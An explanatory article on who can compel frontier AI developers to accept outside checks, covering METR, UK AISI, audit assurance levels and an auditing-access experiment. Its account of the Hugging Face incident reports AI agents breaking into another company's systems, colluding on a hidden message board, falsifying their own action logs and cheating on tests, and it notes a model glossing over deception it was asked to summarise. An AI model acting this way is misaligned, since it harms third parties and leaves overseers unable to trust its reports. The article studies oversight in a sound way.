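# Who can make AI developers comply: the legal status of independent evaluators

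## What makes a check on an AI developer binding?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, these developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks or a novice make a biological weapon. Most also publish a safety framework, a document on how the company measures severe risks and what it will do to limit them. Since 2023, outside nonprofits, private firms and government institutes have also tested the models.

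Most of these outside evaluators need the developer's permission to work. The developer chooses which version of the model they see and for how long, and its contract often governs what they may publish. An evaluator that finds something alarming can tell the company and perhaps the public, but it cannot stop the release. A check is binding only if the developer faces a sanction, such as a fine or a court order, for ignoring the result. Even a good test is not binding unless someone has the legal power to act on the result and receives it in a form they can use.

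### Evaluation, verification and audit

Politicians and journalists often say "audit" for any outside look at an AI model, which hides a real difference. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the most careful definitions. (The paper has 48 authors, several of them on the staff of evaluators, so it is partly the field's case for itself, but the definitions are useful whatever one thinks of the case.)

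Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or of the organisation that runs it, such as counting how many steps of a simulated network attack a model can complete. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the organisation meets a standard or that its information is accurate. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor of frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best, needs deep and secure access to non-public information.

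An audit can reach conclusions about a developer's conduct that a regulator or a court can act on, because it starts from a standard. One such conclusion is "The developer released the model without the safeguard that its rules require." A measurement such as "The model completed 14 of 20 steps" does not show whether the developer did anything wrong. But an audit binds nobody on its own. Brundage and colleagues treat auditing as a complement to regulation and say it needs meaningful standards with strong incentives to comply.

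They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first level corresponds to the best current practice. At the fourth, an audit could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. If they are right, even an authority with unlimited legal power could not yet get an audit that rules out such deception by ordering one.

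### Who does the checking

The first check on a developer is its own safety staff, who usually know the model best. But they work for a company that wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

The next group is private evaluators, the best known of which is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Another, the British organisation Apollo Research, tests models for deceptive behaviour. Such groups often depend on developers' permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen past model evaluation reports, twelve of which were partnerships with the developer. METR produced the other three without company involvement, and all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek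 and Qwen, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Evaluators without permission can test a closed model only once the public can use it.

Governments have set up testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. However, a testing institute is not a regulator, even when both belong to the same government.

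Licensed auditors already check company accounts, but they are new to AI. Some proposals would have a government designate or license private evaluators, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess developers. In July 2026 six members of the US House of Representatives from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, with the Department of Commerce accrediting the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The table gives the usual position of each type of body, including regulators and courts, though particular statutes vary.

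| Checker | Who appoints it | Can it demand access? | Who receives its findings | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety staff | The developer | Only as far as management allows | Management, sometimes the board | Whatever company rules permit, and management can change the rules |
| Private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research) | Nobody; the developer invites them, or they test public models uninvited | No | The developer, and the public as far as the contract allows | Nothing |
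| Government testing institutes (UK AISI, CAISI) | A government | Testing before release has rested mainly on agreement with developers | The developer and the government | Nothing through a test alone; another authority would have to act |
| Licensed auditors, including IVOs | A government licenses them; the developer often picks and pays one | Yes, if the licensing law grants it | The developer, and an authority if the law requires it | Usually nothing, though they may refuse a certificate |
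| Regulators | A legislature or government | Yes, within the limits of their statute | The regulator itself, which may publish them | Corrections, limits on sale or fines, depending on the statute |
| Courts | The state | Yes, once somebody brings a case | The parties and usually the public | Injunctions (orders to do something or stop), civil penalties (sums of money without a criminal conviction), damages |

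### Five links from a rule to a penalty

A binding check needs five things:

1. A standard, which states what the developer must do or avoid.
2. Access to the models, records and staff that show whether the developer complied.
3. A finding, meaning a conclusion with evidence behind it that the developer did or did not comply.
4. A referral, which passes the finding to an authority that can sue, fine or give orders.
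5. A sanction that the authority can actually impose.

A developer's written standard does not by itself make a check binding. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold comes from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite. If METR had judged that the model reached the threshold, any consequence would have depended on OpenAI or on some law outside the framework.

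The events of summer 2026 show how much the second link depends on who is asking. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A group of House Democrats under Representative Greg Casar sent the company questions and asked for its logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office called the response insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, so OpenAI faced little consequence beyond some embarrassment for refusing. State law officers were in a stronger position. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

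Those inquiries began with what the company had chosen to reveal. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) stressed that if the companies had kept quiet about that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. That may be slightly too strong, since the victim of a hack can notice it, and outside researchers later found further traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites. But neither victims nor researchers have a right to inspect the developer.

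A check can fail because a later step is missing, even when the early steps are sound, as an invented case shows. A developer promises in its safety framework not to release any model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen unless the safeguards withstand expert attack. It invites an evaluator to test a model for three weeks. The evaluator's biologists get past the safeguards in 31 of 50 attempts, and nobody at the company disputes the report. But the contract allows the evaluator to report only to the developer. The managers read the report, note that a competitor is about to launch, and release the model on schedule.

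The contract could instead let the evaluator send its report to a state attorney general, but the release would still go ahead if no law in that state penalized breaking such a promise. Making five hundred attempts instead of fifty would not have changed the outcome in either case. The managers might have delayed the release anyway, out of conscience or fear of the press, but the decision would still have been theirs.

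One organisation does not need to hold all five links. An evaluator that can order nothing could form part of a binding check if a statute gave it access and obliged a regulator to respond to its findings. Arnold and Llerena proposed roughly this division of labour after the Hugging Face incident. Common Dreams reported that they wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in outside experts such as METR. Their model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States and can compel evidence by subpoena.

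### Independence, competence and authority

Independence, competence and authority are separate properties, though arguments about outside evaluators often mistakenly treat them as one. Independence is freedom from any stake in the result. Competence is the ability to find out what is true about a model or a company. Authority is the power to make the developer respond. A judge may have independence and authority but know nothing about language models. A developer's own safety staff may know more about them than anyone else but lack both independence and authority.

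METR's position at Anthropic is a good test of the distinction. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared this with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has there. These are separate claims, and some have better evidence than others.

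The record on independence is mixed. METR relies mainly on donations, refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

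METR has, however, criticized one of its hosts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. One critical review does not prove that METR is impartial, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that social ties dictate its results.

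Competence is a problem for everyone in the field, whatever their legal status. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year or so, said the science was too new for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* found that AI systems were still evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

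Legal power does not settle how an evaluator should score a test, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. If a statute had set a limit of 40 hours, the model would have been under it or far over it depending on how the evaluator chose to score the cheating.

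Gyges has the stronger argument on authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed that METR's access had begun and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise and independence, including no equity in the company they evaluate. It also points to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. These steps improve access, and publication makes findings harder to suppress, but they do not give METR the power to compel anything. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) also questions whether the scheme will create meaningful oversight.

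### METR's own account of its role

In 2024, METR noted some confusion about whether it was an auditor and said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. It described its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. The work was covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to release. METR's access was also limited. For GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities) and never saw the version that OpenAI released.

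METR has not withdrawn that position. In a note to its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR wrote that readers should not take the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The reason was that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI did not use the review this way, that both sides informally understood it to be only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. METR also saw an advantage in trying out evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

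Since 2024, METR has begun investigating incidents and reviewing developers' risk reports as well as measuring what models can do, and it publishes much more. It has also looked to governments for the power it lacks to compel developers. In its 2024 statement, METR said that any expansion into formal evaluation would depend partly on whether governments would mandate access. In March 2025, it advised the US government to prepare for requiring external oversight of developers' safety plans above some threshold of scale.

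The confusion METR tried to clear up persists. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) called METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, "independent auditing organizations" and described their study of the Hugging Face incident as an independent audit. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). The senator's office objected to that limit and demanded to know whether OpenAI had refused them anything.

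## What can an evaluator do when the developer sets the terms?

OpenAI could limit what METR and Redwood looked at because the two groups were there by invitation. A developer controls which model version an invited evaluator tests, which questions it may study, which records it sees, how much time and computing power it gets, whether it may publish and whether it can return. The evaluator can negotiate all of these terms, but if the offer is bad, its main alternative is to decline and test the public product.

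METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, is a fairly ordinary example. According to METR (2026), Anthropic paid it nothing and gave it access to an early version of the model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses), along with some internal information. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final wording. METR's observations date from September 23, and the summary appeared almost seven weeks later in Anthropic's own system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. It also pointed readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

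The investigators who went into OpenAI published far more about their terms, which makes their inquiry the best case to study.

### Six days at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt tried to work out what the agents that hacked Hugging Face had been doing and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood but was on contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, eight days after the company disclosed its role in the hack, and started work on its premises that evening. OpenAI paid no fee.

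The agreement fixed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to the behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also set the date range, June 26 to July 13, which is wider than the July 7 to 13 range Fortune reported. Nearly all the records the investigators read, however, came from July 7 or later.

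The exclusions mattered at least as much. The investigators could not study whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, the company's plans to prevent a repeat, and the effectiveness of its safeguards, over which California has since sued it.

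About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing explanations of the behaviour in the most direct way, by putting the model in a similar situation and watching what it did.

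The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. At first they received only about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a partial copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full contents of the board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

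On August 3 the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but said they would go ahead without it as long as they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take much longer, and invited them back for two days. On that visit they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript they held (OpenAI later matched six). OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. With these they could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them.

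The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries, and all the ones the investigators found were small tests.

METR's bargaining power here seems to have come from its freedom to describe the gaps in what it had seen. OpenAI arranged the third visit to address limitations that the investigators had described in their second draft. The company had announced an outside inquiry, so it presumably did not want the report to warn that the investigators had seen less than a third of the evidence. A developer that cared less about its reputation could have accepted the warning and refused another visit.

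The evaluators also depended on OpenAI for computing power. A single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not read 1,300 of them. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of API credits that OpenAI supplied free. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised their usage cap from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also switched off filters that had been interfering with their analysis.

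The investigators could not have done the work in the time available without this help, but the credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary glossed over plainly deceptive behaviour. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

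OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It used this right to cut some details of how it had trained the main model and to limit verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They stated at the top of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

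That statement gave the investigators some protection. They could have changed it if OpenAI had insisted on cutting something important and refused any wording that acknowledged the cut. Readers would then have known that something was missing, but not what it was.

### What the inquiry established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, largely because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat on the test. The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though a handful had briefly considered it.

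Wijk and colleagues also corrected the public account of why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In July OpenAI had reported that the agents did so to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

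OpenAI published its own account on the same day, August 26, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credited METR and Redwood with the new details about the message board, including the number of agents, and noted that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues did describe its central constraint, that agents had to solve each task by one specified method and would fail if they used another.

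### Was it independent?

Critics said no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could strike out passages. They also thought OpenAI was getting credit for an outside inquiry while keeping control of it. Some objected to the tiny team and the narrow questions. Wijk and colleagues stood by their substantive conclusions, thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming at a busy time, and said the exercise set an excellent precedent.

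If independence means having no stake in the result, the critics are right. METR took no fee, but it needs developers to keep inviting it. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They did not list the judgment calls, so readers cannot tell how these concerns changed the report.

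It is much less clear that the redactions did serious damage. Investigators set on protecting OpenAI would hardly have reported that 700 of its agents attacked another company and that dozens had learned to falsify their own records. The choice of questions probably affected the result more. A statement about redactions can only cover what the investigators saw, and the agreement kept them from examining the training process and OpenAI's response to the incident. The report is therefore little help in judging whether OpenAI's fixes will work, however honest it is about everything else.

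If METR had turned the offer down, the public would have had OpenAI's account and a technical one from Hugging Face, which had seen the attack only as its target. Accepting the terms and publishing them looks like the better decision, as long as nobody treats the result as an audit.

### The access METR had asked for

On July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what a proper inquiry needs. According to The Decoder's summary, METR said a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower first look could give the public basic facts sooner. The table compares the access METR listed with the access Wijk and colleagues had.

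| What METR wanted for a thorough inquiry | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model; access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
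| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, for example to count similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| For the deepest inquiries, experiments that remove part of the training data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

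By the end, the investigators had most of what they needed to say what happened. Nearly everything still missing concerned the cause. Without access to the main model or the training data, they could describe the agents' stated reasons but could not find out which part of the training had produced them. METR had wanted a full inquiry to cover that and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause.

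In early 2026, METR had already worked inside several companies at once, in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, The Decoder reported. In May, METR published 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from restricted environments, some had made up results, and some had tried to hide what they had done.

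OpenAI's terms barred the later inquiry from asking whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, but the pilot partly answers that question. Its 44 incidents across the industry suggest that the attack was part of one, although most were presumably far less serious. Working with four companies together may also give an evaluator more leverage, because a company that pulls out or demands softer wording would have to explain why its three rivals did not. But the developers still chose to take part, and METR could count only the incidents it was able to document at those companies, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

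### When the developer refuses entry

Bargaining over terms does not help an evaluator if the developer refuses it access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to UK AISI, the British government's testing institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received access.

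A developer that can choose its evaluators can exclude one and welcome another in the same month, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites tests by METR as consistent with the company's own view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on September 9, as the refusal was making news, Anthropic promised an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI "wide-ranging access."

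UK AISI was probably not left out for lack of competence. In April it had tested a preview of the original Mythos, which became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August its staff had also noticed agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions during its tests.

The institute could not make up for the refusal by testing the public product. Anthropic sold the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, but with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An outsider could use Fable 5.1 to test how well the safeguards held, but would find it much harder to learn what the model could do without them for, say, a spy agency that had stolen it.

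Anthropic gave no public reason for its decision. The Next Web reported that British officials feared American developers were turning protectionist. In June, the United States had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, which cut off foreign users (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The British government avoided a public quarrel. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

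In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the justification, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House's wishes may also explain the first refusal, but that is a guess, since news of the request came more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released.

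Britain regained access after 17 days, and on October 12 the government announced that UK AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

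Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could give it one. They recommended that the institute put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as building up British assurance firms and researching ways to verify what AI systems are doing. Others were harsher in September. The Next Web quoted the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

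*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. It stresses that UK AISI is not a regulator. In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

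A British statute would have limited reach, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which the committee described as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could perhaps make evaluator access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give developers a reason to cooperate, but they could also release their strongest models elsewhere first, and a request from their own government might still matter more to them.

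So far the British government has relied on persuasion. On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, but the announcement did not require developers to accept it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

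## How far does the quality of a test depend on the authority behind it?

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, UK AISI still had its staff and methods but could not use them on the model it wanted to test. Either a legal right of access or an invitation on good terms would have solved that problem, but neither improves the design of a test. The importance of legal power to test quality therefore depends on how much a good evaluator loses by seeing less, and on how much developers will show it voluntarily.

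### What an evaluator can see

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, as a customer would. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the logits (the raw scores from which the model picks its next word) or the activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). White-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

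Evaluators with black-box access can be in very different positions, because one may have only the public product while another has a version without safeguards. In December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Even access to a model's weights reveals little about how a company behaves. To learn that, an evaluator needs records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of release decisions, reports of past incidents and conversations with staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company, because developers run many models at once and the riskiest may be one that the public never sees. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model, so even a perfect test of OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

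Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list seven security risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen login credentials and access that continues after the evaluation ends. A law could force a developer to accept these risks but could not remove them, though better technology might. Brundage and colleagues mention trials in which Anthropic and UK AISI used secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a chip, so that each side could keep its secrets from the other. So far the trials have involved only small models that are not in commercial use.

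### An experiment with simulated auditors

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures the value of giving auditors more access. It uses "authority" to mean the information and resources an auditor has, rather than the power to make a developer respond.

The researchers replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries (data) and the size of the probe (computing power). The probe first received only the model's output, then also its raw scores, and then its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They trained probes 64 times at each combination of access, data and computing power, and scored them on cases not used in training.

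One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and measured the average error of the probes' estimates. A larger probe cut this error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on how many queries it had. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a fact about the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them can work it out.

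Another task was to catch a developer that manipulates the evidence by passing off the model's response to a different input as its answer to the auditor's query. To make this hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

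Probes with access only to the output scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The average was roughly 0.69 with every layer visible, so the typical probe was still far from reliable.

The last task was to detect whether a language model was lying. The researchers used four models whose weights anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts in which the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to a single hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000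 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another, and that a developer unwilling to reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead. That would be reasonable in a fairness audit but useless for catching manipulated evidence, where no number of outputs helped. A developer that manipulates its evidence also has the least reason to volunteer anything better, so a legal right of access would probably improve a test most in this case.

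A dishonest developer might fake the internals too. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers is harder than faking a single answer, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fakery. Running the model on hardware the auditor controls would largely avoid the problem, though that is much more to ask of a developer.

These results are at best a rough guide to audits of real companies. In the fairness and manipulation tasks, the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, trained on artificial data. The probes learned from examples that the researchers had labelled, but an auditor at a real company would rarely have labels for the behaviour they most want to find. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources. Access in these tests meant only access to a network's layers, while Wijk and colleagues learned most of what they reported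 about OpenAI from transcripts and message logs.

The reasons behind the results probably apply to larger systems, even if the numbers do not. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which one team had a language model's weights and training data and another could only query it. Only the team with the weights and data found the model's hidden objective.

### Four levels of assurance

The table shows what each of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels would require.

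| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What it could catch | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
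| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing power and decisions, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety practices; a favourable selection of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, any system or decision, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
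| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2, and levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain. The forecast in January 2026 was that level 2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

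An invited evaluator can do level 1 work, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. Level 2 also seems possible by invitation if the developer is generous, since it mostly requires time, documents and interviews. The employee-like access that Anthropic has promised METR may come close to what level 2 requires.

At level 3 the auditor, rather than the company, decides where to look. It would have the authority to examine any system, process or decision, far beyond the seven questions that OpenAI agreed to. The company would not be allowed to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports. A developer could grant all of this by contract, and a heavy penalty for cancelling might keep the contract in force. But a company with something to hide would presumably decline to sign, whereas a legal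 duty would apply to it anyway.

At Level 4, auditors assume that the company is trying hard to cheat. They would arrive at short notice to inspect buildings and question staff, and destroy some of the company's chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part, because the audit would need legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

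Evaluators without legal power can still draw an adverse inference when a company refuses them access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this when the company has no good reason for refusing, as standards for financial auditors already provide. METR's draft warnings about missing data worked in a similar way at OpenAI. An adverse inference helps readers judge how much to trust the company, but the evaluator still lacks the evidence it was not allowed to see.

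### Testing without permission

Many researchers test models without any special agreement with the developer. Anyone can open an account and ask questions, but a serious safety test often breaks the terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. For example, company policies did not allow researchers to trick ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into ignoring their safeguards (known as jailbreaking) to assess threats to American national security. A researcher who did so risked a ban or even a lawsuit.

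American law adds some uncertainty for independent evaluators. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it concerns security flaws. Stanford HAI notes that research on whether a model is safe or trustworthy has no comparable protection.

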